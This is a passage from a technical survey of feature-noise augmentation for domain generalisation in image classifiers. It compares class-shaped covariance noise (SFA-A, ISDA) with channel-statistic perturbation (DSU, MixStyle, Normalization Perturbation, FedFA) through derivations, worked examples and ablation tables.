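When the training set contains both domains, the shaped noise crosses the class boundary about a tenth as often as white noise and covers the distance between the styles about seven times as often. With a single source domain, the between-domain term vanishes, so the noise still rarely crosses the class boundary but no longer simulates a change of style.

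The example favours shaped noise because the styles differ along one axis and the classes along the other. If the boundary were instead vertical and one unit to the right of the photographed horses, shaped noise would carry a photographed horse across it 31% of the time, more often than white noise would. Li and colleagues hope that variation within a class preserves its label, but a class's covariance matrix contains no information about where the other classes are.

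The mix of domains also matters. In the example, the between-domain variance is $16\,\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of painted horses, so it is 4 for an even mix but only 1.44 when nine horses in ten are photographs. The algorithm cannot correct for this without domain labels. It also cannot produce a kind of variation that is absent from the source domains. *ConStyX* (2025), which segments medical images, also draws noise from class covariances. It notes that these alone keep the augmentation within the source domain, so it adds a second signal based on feature gradients.

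There is also a discrepancy in Li and colleagues' description of SFA-A. Their equation computes the covariance from the clean features $z$, as in step 2 above, but their printed algorithm computes it from features to which it has already applied the multiplier and the white offset. For plain feature vectors, this changes the estimate to

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat z\mid y=c)=\Sigma_c+\operatorname{diag}\big(\sigma_1\,\mathbb E[z_k^2\mid y=c]+\sigma_2\big).$$

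In the example with $\sigma_1=\sigma_2=1$, the result is $\operatorname{diag}(9.5,\,1.5)$, and noise of this shape crosses the horizontal boundary 21% of the time instead of 2.3%, so most of the benefit of shaping is lost. The problem is much smaller for feature grids, because averaging over positions reduces the independent noise. With 16 positions and similar values at each, the crossing rate is about 4%.

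### A closed form for the average over all draws

SFA-A draws new noise at each training step. If the noise enters just before a linear classifier, training can instead account for all possible draws at once. *Implicit Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Networks* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2019) derived a formula for doing so two years before SFA-A. Its method, ISDA, uses the same kind of class-conditional covariance as SFA-A but never samples from it.

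Let $a$ be the final features of an image of class $y$, and let the classifier give class $j$ the score $w_j^{\top}a+b_j$. Replace $a$ by a noisy version $\tilde a\sim\mathcal N(a,\lambda\Sigma_y)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the noise. With $v_j=w_j-w_y$, the cross-entropy loss on the noisy features is

$$\ell(\tilde a)=-\log\frac{e^{w_y^{\top}\tilde a+b_y}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^{\top}\tilde a+b_j}}=\log\sum_j e^{\,v_j^{\top}\tilde a+b_j-b_y}.$$

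The average of this over the noise has no simple formula. But the logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb E[\ell(\tilde a)]\;\le\;\log\sum_j\mathbb E\big[e^{\,v_j^{\top}\tilde a+b_j-b_y}\big].$$

Each exponent on the right is a Gaussian random number with mean $v_j^{\top}a+b_j-b_y$ and variance $\lambda v_j^{\top}\Sigma_y v_j$. For a Gaussian $X$ with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the moment-generating function gives $\mathbb E[e^X]=e^{m+s^2/2}$. Therefore

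$$\mathbb E[\ell(\tilde a)]\;\le\;\log\sum_j\exp\Big(v_j^{\top}a+b_j-b_y+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,v_j^{\top}\Sigma_y v_j\Big).$$

ISDA minimises the right-hand side. This side is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, except that the score of each wrong class $j$ goes up by $\frac{\lambda}{2}v_j^{\top}\Sigma_y v_j$. The correct class's score stays the same because $v_y=0$. The extra term is large when the classifier distinguishes $j$ from $y$ by a feature that varies a lot within class $y$, so it penalises differences between the two classes' weights along the directions in which class $y$ varies.

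In the horse example with $\lambda=1$, a weight difference of one unit adds $\frac12\cdot4.25=2.125$ to the score for "dog" along the horizontal axis, but only 0.125 along the vertical axis. White noise of equal total variance adds 1.125 along either axis. With shaped noise, the penalty for telling horses from dogs by the horizontal feature, which changes with the style of the picture, is thus 17 times the penalty for using the vertical one.

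The classifier could use only the vertical coordinate $z_2$ and give "dog" a score of $\kappa(z_2-1)$ relative to "horse". For a horse at the centre of its style, the bound is then $\ln(1+e^{-\kappa+\kappa^2/8})$ with shaped noise and $\ln(1+e^{-\kappa+9\kappa^2/8})$ with white noise. Without noise, a larger $\kappa$ always lowers the loss on this horse. With shaped noise, the bound is lowest at $\kappa=4$, where the classifier gives the clean horse a 98% probability of being a horse. With white noise, it is lowest at $\kappa=4/9$, where that probability is only 61%, even though the example is easy to separate.

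The bound is sometimes well above the true average. At $\kappa=1$, the bound for the shaped noise is 0.348 and the average loss from numerical integration is 0.338, but for the white noise the bound is 0.758 and the average is 0.512. For weak noise in a two-class problem, the bound overstates the added loss by a factor of about $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the wrong class, so it is accurate for examples that the network already classifies well. This agrees with a check in the extended version of the ISDA paper, where Wang and colleagues estimated the true average from 1,000 draws while training a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The bound stayed very close to that estimate.

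The derivation requires the scores to be a linear function of the noisy features, so it does not apply to SFA-A on Digits-DG, where the noise passes through another convolutional layer and L2 normalisation before it reaches the classifier.

A network trained with white noise can make the noise relatively weaker by scaling up its features, but this does not work with shaped noise. Multiplying all features by $c$ also multiplies $\Sigma_c$ by $c^2$, so the shaped offset grows in proportion to the features. A network can still weaken shaped noise by packing each class more tightly. ISDA's gradient formulas treat $\Sigma_y$ as a constant and so do not account for this effect, but two-dimensional plots of CIFAR-10 features show tighter clusters with ISDA than without it. Li and colleagues do not report how the size of $\Sigma_c$ changed during training.

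### What the shape adds to accuracy

The table below gives leave-one-domain-out accuracy (%) on Digits-DG for the three components of SFA-A, alone and combined. ERM averages 73.7%.

| Noise | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White offset $\beta$ | 95.9 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 77.0 |
| Class-shaped offset $\xi$ | 95.2 | 64.6 | 66.5 | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Multiplier $\alpha$ | 96.1 | 65.6 | 67.5 | 84.1 | 78.3 |
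| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (SFA-S) | 96.7 | 66.3 | 68.8 | 85.1 | 79.2 |
| $\alpha$ and $\xi$ | 96.0 | 67.2 | 69.4 | 84.4 | 79.3 |
| $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\xi$ (SFA-A) | 96.5 | 66.5 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 79.6 |

Replacing the white offset with the class-shaped one raises the average by 0.3 points when the offset is the only noise and by 0.1 points when the multiplier is also present. Adding the shaped offset to SFA-S raises the average by 0.4 points. Li and colleagues give no error bars, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. A random multiplier, which needs no covariance matrix or class labels, scores one point higher than the shaped offset.

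The two offsets also differ in more than their class-specific shape. The shaped offset has a different total variance, because Li and colleagues did not match the strengths. It takes the same value at every position of a channel, whereas the white offset varies between positions and partly averages out in later layers. The doubled learning rate may be another difference. An offset that is constant across positions but has no class-specific shape would be a useful control. However, SFA-A also beat SFA-S on the other two benchmarks, by 0.7 points on PACS and 0.5 on VLCS, and on Digits-DG it gained 1.5 points on SVHN, one of the two hardest targets.

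The evidence that shape matters is better for ISDA, but it comes from a different task. Wang and colleagues built ISDA for ordinary test sets, whose images come from the same distribution as the training images. On ImageNet, it reduced the error of a ResNet-50 from 23.0% to 21.9% and lengthened training by about 8%. They also replaced the covariance matrix with simpler ones. The table gives the test error (%) of a Wide-ResNet-28-10. Cutout blanks out a random square of the image.

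| Covariance of the noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.82 | 18.58 | 18.05 |
| Identity matrix (white noise) | 3.63 | 18.53 | 17.83 |
| One matrix for all classes | 3.67 | 18.29 | 18.12 |
| One per class, diagonal only | 3.70 | 18.23 | 17.54 |
| One per class, full (ISDA) | 3.58 | 17.98 | 16.95 |

On CIFAR-10, the four kinds of noise differ by at most 0.12 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the ISDA result (0.15). On CIFAR-100, white noise hardly helps, while the full class covariance reduces the error by 0.6 points, or 1.1 with Cutout. On Digits-DG, a white offset did almost as well as a shaped one. The tasks may explain part of this difference. Test images from the training distribution vary in the same ways as the training images of their class, so noise that copies this variation suits them. An unseen domain may differ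 in a direction that the class covariance does not contain.

The noise strength $\lambda$ also mattered more for ISDA than for SFA-S. The error was lowest for $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 1, rose beyond that, and at $\lambda=10$ was slightly higher than without noise. One would expect this if strong noise changes features so much that they no longer match their labels.

Wang and colleagues also compared the bound with explicit sampling, in which the network trains on $M$ noisy copies of each feature vector. With 1, 2 or 5 copies, sampling reduced the error on CIFAR-100, but by less than the bound did. With more copies, its results approached those of the bound. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few draws give a poor estimate of the average loss when there are 640 features. SFA-A uses one draw per class in each batch, so it may lose some of the benefit for the same reason. Covariances learned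 by gradient descent did worse than measured ones, both with sampling and with the bound.

*Semantic Data Augmentation based Distance Metric Learning for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports the one direct test of ISDA on unseen domains. Adding ISDA to FACT, a method that alters the frequency content of images, raised average accuracy on OfficeHome from 66.56% to 68.00%. The gain was largest on art (2.9 points) and smallest on clipart (0.5), the hardest target. However, the FACT results were taken from the paper that introduced it instead of retraining FACT, and there are no error bars. Adding a loss that pulls images of the same class together, without any noise, gave almost the same average, 67.99%. Class-shaped noise may have helped, but the experiment does not show that the noise simulated a domain.

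### Whether class features are Gaussian

The ISDA bound holds for any feature distribution because only the noise has to be Gaussian, but it does not guarantee that the noisy features resemble real ones. In the horse example, the pooled class forms two separate clusters, which no single Gaussian describes well. Noise with covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4.25,\,0.25)$ moves a typical painted horse to within one horizontal unit of the average photographed horse only 6.5% of the time. Equally often, it moves the horse just as far in the opposite direction, where there are no horses.

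Even within a single domain, the features of a class are often far from Gaussian. In a Gaussian with a thousand dimensions, nearly all vectors have about the same length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, checked this in the features of networks trained on ImageNet. In a SwinV2 transformer, the lengths varied much more than they would in a Gaussian, and after they subtracted the class means, the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. DeiT3, another transformer, also had heavy tails. But the features of a similar transformer, trained with a carefully chosen mix of augmentation and regularisation, were close to Gaussian. How close the features are to Gaussian therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on its architecture.

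Müller and Hein found that L2 normalisation, which divides each feature vector by its length, made the features of SwinV2 and DeiT3 more Gaussian. It also made the covariances of different classes more alike, reducing a measure of their disagreement in SwinV2 from 0.26 to 0.12. SFA-A also uses L2 normalisation, but on the final features. In the Digits-DG network, this happens after the noise is added, so it can't improve the covariance estimate.

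Studies of convolutional networks disagree about which layers' features can be modeled with a Gaussian for each class. *Igeood* (2022) reports that, in a DenseNet, each class's individual features passed normality tests in most layers but sometimes failed them in the last block. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) concludes that a Gaussian for each class is appropriate only at the penultimate layer. The two papers used different networks, and *Igeood*'s tests cannot show whether the features are jointly Gaussian because they check one feature at a time. The 2020 paper also includes a small network with three penultimate features, trained on four classes of digits. The classes clearly had different covariances, which supports using a separate covariance matrix for each class.

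*Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian* (Chapman and Farvardin, 2024) examined ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and found that Gaussians fit the feature values very poorly after the first layer. Long-tailed distributions fit better, and the tails generally grew longer with depth. Pairs of features were nearly unrelated at ordinary values but tended to be extreme together, a pattern that a covariance matrix cannot represent. The study pooled all classes, so part of the long tail may come from differences between classes. This makes it weaker evidence against fitting a Gaussian to each class than against fitting one to all classes together.

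*Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) notes that, with large samples and many dimensions, a standard multivariate test can reject normality even when the deviations are too mild to affect later use of the features. Another option is to make the features more Gaussian. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) describes a training method that splits the features into smaller clusters, which reduced the deviation from a Gaussian by more than half compared with a standard classifier. If the domains are pooled, such a split might put painted and photographed horses in different clusters. The covariance within each cluster would then lose the between-domain term that SFA-A relies on.

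The most relevant evidence on accuracy comes from domain adaptation. In *Generative Model Based Noise Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2023) assigned provisional labels to the unlabelled target images and fitted a model to the target features of each class. They then mixed features sampled from this model into the training features of the same class. For the model, they compared a Gaussian with a normalising flow, a neural network that turns Gaussian samples into samples from a more complicated distribution through invertible steps. The table gives average accuracy (%) on PACS over three runs.

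| Source of the features mixed in | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.79 |
| Another image of the same class | 90.50 |
| Gaussian for each class | 90.51 |
| Normalising flow for each class | 91.54 |

The flow beat the Gaussian by about one point, and the Gaussian did no better than mixing in the features of another real image. Deng and colleagues suggest that a class's features across several domains are too complex for a Gaussian. That explanation doesn't fit well with their design, because each model describes only the target domain. The Gaussian could also have done worse because its large covariance matrix was poorly estimated from provisionally labelled images. Since their method uses target images, the one-point gain may not carry over to SFA-A, which has none.

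### Rare classes, many dimensions and early training

A covariance matrix for $k$ features has $k(k+1)/2$ separate entries, and a training set often has too few images of a class to estimate them all. The consequence is easiest to see by writing the noise in another way. Suppose the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ comes from the feature vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$ of $n$ images with mean $\bar z$. Then

$$\xi=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,(z_i-\bar z),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

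has exactly the distribution $\mathcal N(0,\hat\Sigma)$. Class-shaped noise is a random mixture of the differences between actual images and their mean. It covers at most $n-1$ directions, however many features there are.

On PACS, Li and colleagues updated the matrices every 12 batches. If each batch holds 42 images, as on Digits-DG, an update uses about 72 images per class. ResNet-18 ends with 512 features, so at that layer a single update would leave at least 441 directions without shaped noise. Older updates add some directions, but their weight fades quickly. The white offset in SFA-A covers the missing directions, which may be one reason the full combination scored best.

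Full matrices also take up a lot of memory. For a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 final features, the matrices for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would occupy about 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Wang and colleagues kept only the diagonals on ImageNet. Doing the same on CIFAR-100 raised the error by 0.25 points without Cutout and 0.59 with it.

Noise based on a class's own variation works worst for rare classes. In long-tailed datasets, a few classes have most of the images and many have only a handful. *MetaSAug* (2021) reports that ISDA performs poorly on such data because the rare classes have too few images to estimate a reasonable covariance. *LCReg* (2023) reports that the noise can even do harm, and instead estimates covariances for latent categories that several classes share. In *Imagine by Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021) borrow directions of variation from similar classes for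 each rare class.

Domain generalisation has a related problem. If all training images of giraffes are photographs, the between-domain term for giraffes is zero, however many photographs there are. Borrowing the covariance of horses, which appear in several styles, might supply the missing variation. But Chen and colleagues designed their method for long-tailed data, so its value for unseen domains is an open question.

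Early in training, neither the features nor their covariances carry much information about the classes. Li and colleagues train without noise for the first 500 steps. Wang and colleagues increase the noise strength gradually, with $\lambda=(t/T)\lambda_0$ at step $t$ of $T$. Holding $\lambda$ constant instead raised the error on CIFAR-100 from 17.98% to 18.33%.

The two methods also differ in how long they remember old features. ISDA weights all images since the start of training equally. If the estimate so far rests on $n$ images with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and a new batch has $m$ images with mean $\mu'$ and covariance $\Sigma'$, the update is

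$$\Sigma\leftarrow\frac{n\Sigma+m\Sigma'}{n+m}+\frac{nm}{(n+m)^2}(\mu-\mu')(\mu-\mu')^{\top}.$$

This is the same as the decomposition by domain, with old and new images in place of the domains. It preserves the differences between styles even if each batch contains only one style, whereas SFA-A needs several styles within the same group of batches. However, the features change as the network learns, and the update counts this drift as variation within the class. Estimates from an almost untrained network also keep their full weight. SFA-A avoids most of the drift by discarding old features within a few updates, but each of its estimates then uses far fewer images.

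## Noise on channel means and standard deviations

DSU (Domain Shifts with Uncertainty) and related methods perturb only two numbers per channel, its mean and standard deviation over all positions in an image. By comparison, the covariance matrix of one class has more than 131,000 distinct entries for a layer with 512 features. The methods assume that these *channel statistics* carry much of an image's style (its colours, texture and contrast), while the pattern of strong and weak positions carries the content. If so, changing the statistics turns a photographed horse into something like a painted one, and the label "horse" remains correct.

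### Style in channel statistics

The assumption comes from image generation. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, built a system that repaints a photograph in the style of any painting. One network computes features $x$ of the photograph and $y$ of the painting. The system then gives the photograph's features the painting's channel statistics:

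$$\operatorname{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y).$$

A second network turns the result back into an image. Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high mean in this channel. After the swap, the photograph's features have the same high mean, but the channel's values are still highest in the same places as before.

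Another experiment tested whether the statistics capture more than contrast. Instance normalisation, which gives every image the same channel statistics, made a style-transfer network learn faster than batch normalisation did. This advantage persisted when all training images had the same contrast, but shrank considerably when all had roughly the same style. The result supports the assumption that channel statistics carry style in networks that generate images, but a classifier might use its channel statistics differently.

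In *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) plotted the channel statistics of a ResNet classifier trained on PACS. The statistics clustered by domain in the first three of the four blocks and corresponded closely to class in the last. In *Normalization Perturbation*, Fan, Segu and colleagues (2022) compared street scenes with foggy versions and found that the channel statistics differed most in the shallow layers. Style also seems concentrated in a minority of channels. When they transferred style through only the 20% of channels whose statistics differed most, the image took on the new style, while transferring it through the other 80% had little effect.

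### DSU step by step

Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, replace the painting's statistics with random ones. For a batch of $B$ images, DSU works as follows:

1. For each image $b$ and channel $c$, compute the mean $\mu_{bc}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{bc}$ over all positions.
2. For each channel, measure how far these statistics spread across the batch:
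$$s_{\mu,c}^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_{bc}-\bar\mu_c)^2,\qquad s_{\sigma,c}^2=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\sigma_{bc}-\bar\sigma_c)^2,$$
where $\bar\mu_c$ and $\bar\sigma_c$ are the batch averages.
3. Draw new statistics around the old ones, with standard Gaussian $\varepsilon_\mu$ and $\varepsilon_\sigma$:
$$\hat\mu_{bc}=\mu_{bc}+\varepsilon_\mu s_{\mu,c},\qquad \hat\sigma_{bc}=\sigma_{bc}+\varepsilon_\sigma s_{\sigma,c}.$$
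4. Rescale the features, keeping the class label:
$$\hat x=\hat\sigma_{bc}\,\frac{x-\mu_{bc}}{\sigma_{bc}}+\hat\mu_{bc}.$$

Suppose a batch has four images, and one channel's means in these images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, and the squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The spread of the means is $s_\mu=\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$. If the channel's standard deviations are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the same calculation gives $s_\sigma\approx0.07$.

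Suppose the draws for the third image, which has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, are $\varepsilon_\mu=-1.5$ and $\varepsilon_\sigma=0.8$. The new mean is about 0.26 and the new standard deviation about 0.36. A position with value 0.9 was one standard deviation above the old mean, so it moves to $0.26+0.36=0.62$. A position with value 0.45 moves to about 0.09. If the channel responds to red, the image becomes less red overall, but the same position remains the reddest.

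This order holds only if the new standard deviation is positive, which the formula does not guarantee. If the channel is almost flat on some image, with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 44% of draws are negative and swap its strong and weak positions. Most draws also make the faint pattern several times stronger. DSU therefore preserves content less strictly than the style argument implies.

Li, Dai and colleagues insert six DSU modules in a ResNet, one after the first convolution, one after the next pooling layer and one after each of the four blocks. Each module is active with probability 0.5 during training and off at test time. If the modules switch on independently, only one training pass in 64 is free of noise. SFA-S, by contrast, computes a loss on clean features at every step.

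Like class-shaped noise, this noise grows with the features, but a network can weaken it by making the statistics of different images more alike. This is desirable if the images differ mainly in style. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) derive such an effect in *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization*, an extended version of the DSU paper, and conclude that DSU implicitly aligns the statistics of the source domains. They also add a step at test time that adjusts each image's statistics without retraining.

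### What the batch spread contributes

Li, Dai and colleagues replaced the batch spread with simpler choices. The table gives average leave-one-domain-out accuracy (%) on PACS.

| Noise on the channel statistics | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 79.0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 76.9 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 81.2 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.01 | 79.3 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.001 | 79.1 |
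| Gaussian, average spread for all channels | 80.2 |
| Uniform between $-s$ and $s$ | 81.9 |
| Gaussian, own spread for each channel (DSU) | 84.1 |

The strength of the noise matters here, unlike for SFA-S on Digits-DG. Very weak noise has almost no effect, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 does harm. The best fixed size depends on the task, and 0.01 worked best for a model trained on computer-game street scenes and tested on real ones. Giving each channel its own spread instead of the average accounts for 3.9 of the 5.1 points DSU gains. As in the SFA-S ablation, uniform noise may do worse only because it is weaker than the Gaussian noise.

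### Why a shared shift survives averaging

SFA-S draws separate noise for every position in a feature grid, whereas DSU moves a whole channel together. A ResNet typically ends with a grid of 7 by 7 positions, averages each channel over the 49 values and passes only the averages to the classifier. If each position receives independent noise $n_p$ with standard deviation $s$, the noise in the average has standard deviation

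$$\operatorname{sd}\Big(\frac1{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49}n_p\Big)=\frac{\sqrt{49}\,s}{49}=\frac{s}{7}.$$

A shift $\delta$ shared by all 49 positions changes the average by $\delta$. With the spread of 0.22 from the example, the noise that reaches the classifier has a standard deviation of about 0.03 if it is independent across positions and 0.22 if it is shared.

Zhou and Konukoglu (2023), in *FedFA*, write this kind of perturbation as added noise, which for DSU gives

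$$\hat x-x=\varepsilon_\sigma s_\sigma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\varepsilon_\mu s_\mu.$$

The first term averages to zero over the positions because $x-\mu$ does. So when noise is added immediately before the final averaging, only the noise on the mean affects the prediction.

The calculation assumes that no nonlinearity or convolution comes between the noise and the average. A ReLU gives independent noise on a channel of zeros a positive mean of about $0.4s$, although the fluctuation around this mean still shrinks sevenfold. A convolution that averages neighbouring positions preserves a shared shift and weakens independent noise, while an edge-detecting filter, whose weights sum to zero, cancels the shared shift and lets independent noise through.

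Fan and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise by training an object detector on clear street scenes and testing it in fog. Mean average precision, a standard score for detection, was 22.0 without noise, 25.3 with independent noise at every activation and 44.0 with noise shared across each channel. This result is consistent with the averaging argument. It may also be due to fog changing contrast across the whole image, which particularly suits channel-wide noise.

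### Other ways to choose new statistics

*MixStyle* takes new statistics from another image. Without domain labels, it shuffles the batch to pair each image $x$ with a random partner $x'$, and computes

$$\hat\mu=\lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(x'),\qquad \hat\sigma=\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(x').$$

The weight $\lambda$ comes from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution. About four draws in five lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so an image usually keeps almost all of its own statistics or takes almost all of its partner's. The same $\lambda$ applies to every channel, so MixStyle preserves the way channels vary together, but it can't produce statistics outside the range of the batch. In the worked example, the third image's mean stays between 0.2 and 0.8. DSU moves it outside that range 22% of the time, but draws each channel separately, so the combination may not match any real style.

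*Normalization Perturbation* requires neither a partner nor a batch. Fan and colleagues multiply each channel's standard deviation by a random $\alpha$ and its mean by a random $\beta$:

$$\hat x=\alpha x+(\beta-\alpha)\mu.$$

The method draws both multipliers from a Gaussian centred on 1 with a scale of 0.75 and applies them only after the first two stages of the network. The noise is proportional to the image's statistics, so a channel with a high mean receives a large shift even if that mean hardly differs between images. If 0.75 is the standard deviation, about 9% of the values of $\alpha$ are negative and invert the channel's pattern. These inversions are not essential, because uniform multipliers between 0 and 2, which are never negative, scored 42.0 in fog, close to the Gaussian's 44.0.

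A second version, NP+, is meant to apply more noise to channels whose means vary more across the batch. It replaces $(\beta-\alpha)\mu$ with $\delta(\beta-\alpha)\mu$, where $\delta$ is the variance of the channel's mean divided by the largest such variance. As printed, however, this formula does not reduce the noise in stable channels. At $\delta=0$ it becomes $\hat x=\alpha x$, which disturbs the mean as strongly as at $\delta=1$ but multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

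*Feature-based Style Randomization for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2021) trains a module to generate new feature statistics. The module passes an image's statistics through a small encoder, blends the result with Gaussian noise and decodes it into new statistics. It is trained to make the domain hard to recognise while keeping the class recognisable. The method therefore needs domain labels, and each source domain has its own module.

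Without the encoder and decoder, training collapsed and accuracy on PACS fell to 16.5%, little better than guessing among seven classes. DSU shows that adding noise directly to the statistics need not have this effect. Wang, Qi and colleagues probably got a different result because they blend the original statistics with noise in random proportions, so without the learned module, noise of a fixed size may largely replace the originals. DSU centres its noise on the original statistics and scales it to each channel.

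*Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) splits the features into a smooth, low-frequency part and a detailed, high-frequency part. To protect content, it gives new channel means and standard deviations, drawn from a Gaussian, only to the smooth part.

### The batch has to contain the variation

Suppose the images with means 0.2 and 0.4 in the worked example are paintings and those with 0.6 and 0.8 are photographs. The domain means are then 0.3 and 0.7. The difference between domains contributes 0.04 of the total variance of 0.05, and the variation within them contributes 0.01. With paintings alone, the standard deviation of the means would be 0.1 instead of 0.22.

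Zhou and colleagues tested how batch composition affects MixStyle. MixStyle raised accuracy on PACS from 79.5% to 80.4% when each batch came from a single domain, and to 82.8% when batches mixed domains, even without domain labels. The small gain with single-domain batches suggests that images within a domain also differ somewhat in style.

Batch size seems to matter less. Li, Dai and colleagues trained with batches of 16 to 256 images, and DSU's gain over ERM stayed between 3.9 and 5.1 points with no clear trend. This is plausible because the spread is a single number per channel. If the channel means are roughly Gaussian, 16 images are enough to estimate their spread to within about 18%, and 64 images to within about 9%.

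The problem is unavoidable in federated training, where hospitals or other clients train a shared model without pooling their images. Each client's batch then contains only its own data. In FedFA, each client also sends running averages of its channel statistics to the server, which computes how much these averages vary between clients. The server turns the result into a weight $w_c$ for each channel, and the weights average 1. For the noise on the mean, each client uses the variance

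$$(1+w_c)\,s_{\mu,c}^2,$$

and it treats the standard deviation in the same way. Channels that differ between hospitals therefore receive more noise. But the server's information only multiplies the client's own variance. If a channel is constant within one hospital, its noise is zero there, however much it differs elsewhere. FedFA also has to know which client each image belongs to, and this serves as a domain label.

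### Statistics that carry class information

The four images in the example could instead be two dogs and two horses in the same style. DSU would compute the same spread of 0.22, but this spread would now measure a difference between classes. Because DSU pools all classes, it treats both cases the same way.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation*, treat feature statistics as evidence of the class, so when they swap statistics between two images, they also mix the labels. A network that received only the statistics of its first layer classified CIFAR-100 images much better than chance. But their main method computes the mean and standard deviation across channels at each position, which leaves a rough picture of the object, so the result is weak evidence about statistics computed over positions.

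MixStyle provides better evidence. Adding it to the last ResNet block as well as the first three reduced accuracy on PACS from 82.8% to 75.6%, below ERM's 79.5%. After the last block, the network averages each channel over its positions, so the channel means are the features that the classifier receives. Giving an image of a horse the channel means of an image of a dog therefore does not preserve its label.

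DSU also perturbs the last block but does not cause this damage. A simplified case suggests why. Suppose that a batch has equal numbers of dogs and horses, and that in each of $k$ channels the mean is $-s$ for every dog and $+s$ for every horse. The standard deviation of these means across the batch is then $s$ in every channel. Each class lies $s\sqrt k$ from the midpoint between them, while DSU's noise along the line joining them has a standard deviation of only $s$. With 512 channels, crossing the midpoint would take a draw more than 22 standard deviations from zero. DSU draws its noise independently for each channel, so the draws almost never move all the channels toward the other class, whereas MixStyle does so whenever the partner belongs to that class.

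The same arithmetic is also evidence against DSU as a simulator of new domains. If the two groups are paintings and photographs instead of dogs and horses, DSU will almost never turn the statistics of one into those of the other. Even with 64 channels, as in an early ResNet block, reaching the midpoint between them would take an eight-standard-deviation draw. Real styles differ less uniformly across channels than in this example, but a change of style still involves many channels.

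### What the altered features look like

Reconstructed images are a more direct check. Li, Dai and colleagues inserted DSU into Huang and Belongie's style-transfer network, which can turn features back into images, and reported varied changes in surroundings, texture and contrast. Liu and colleagues used a similar pretrained network but found that images reconstructed from DSU's features looked largely like the originals. Their own feature-mixing method produced visible changes, such as a more complex background behind an elephant. Both groups show selected examples that favour their own method, so the pictures alone are not enough to establish how much DSU changes an image.

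Liu and colleagues also measured the distance between the original and altered features with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of vectors. On PACS, the distance was 0.031 for MixStyle, 0.070 for DSU and 0.148 for their own method. MixStyle's low figure is hard to interpret because exchanging statistics within a batch can change every image while leaving the collection much the same. DSU does not have this problem because its noise widens the range of the statistics. Its modest distance is consistent with the reconstructions that resemble the originals.

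If DSU rarely produces a recognisably new style, it may improve accuracy by making the network less dependent on the exact level of any one channel. Results from different layers give some support to this. Fan and colleagues found that noise after the second stage raised the detection score in fog to 41.5, but noise after the third stage raised it only to 27.7, as one would expect if style lies in shallow layers. DSU did not work better in shallow layers on PACS, where it scored 82.2% in the four earliest positions, 83.5% in the four latest and 84.1% in all six. The differences are small, and Li, Dai and colleagues chose the positions by accuracy on the target domains, but the results do not suggest that DSU works only by changing style in shallow layers.

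### Shifts that are not style

DSU, MixStyle and Normalization Perturbation each scale and shift a channel by the same amount at every position. They can make an image paler or its texture stronger, but cannot rotate an animal, lengthen its legs or change only the vegetation behind it. In deeper layers, a channel might respond to grass, so noise on its mean could loosely imitate a change of habitat. This does not seem to be enough for the changing backgrounds of TerraIncognita, where Liu and colleagues measured lower accuracy for DSU than for ERM.

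Transformers require a different definition of the statistics, because a vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each by a vector called a token. *TFS-ViT* (Noori, Cheraghalikhani and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea by mixing normalisation statistics of tokens between images from different domains. It also uses the network's attention maps to compute and mix separate statistics for different regions, since a single set for the whole image ignores differences between them. The averaging argument does not apply directly either, because many vision transformers classify from a special class token, which collects information from the patches with learned, unequal weights. How much independent noise cancels then depends on how many patches receive substantial weight.

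## When noise is a good model of domain shift

A theorem supports using noise to model domain shift for linear predictors with squared loss. Under its assumptions, training with random noise minimises the loss on the worst domain in a set determined by the noise covariance. Deep networks satisfy only some of these assumptions.

### The linear case

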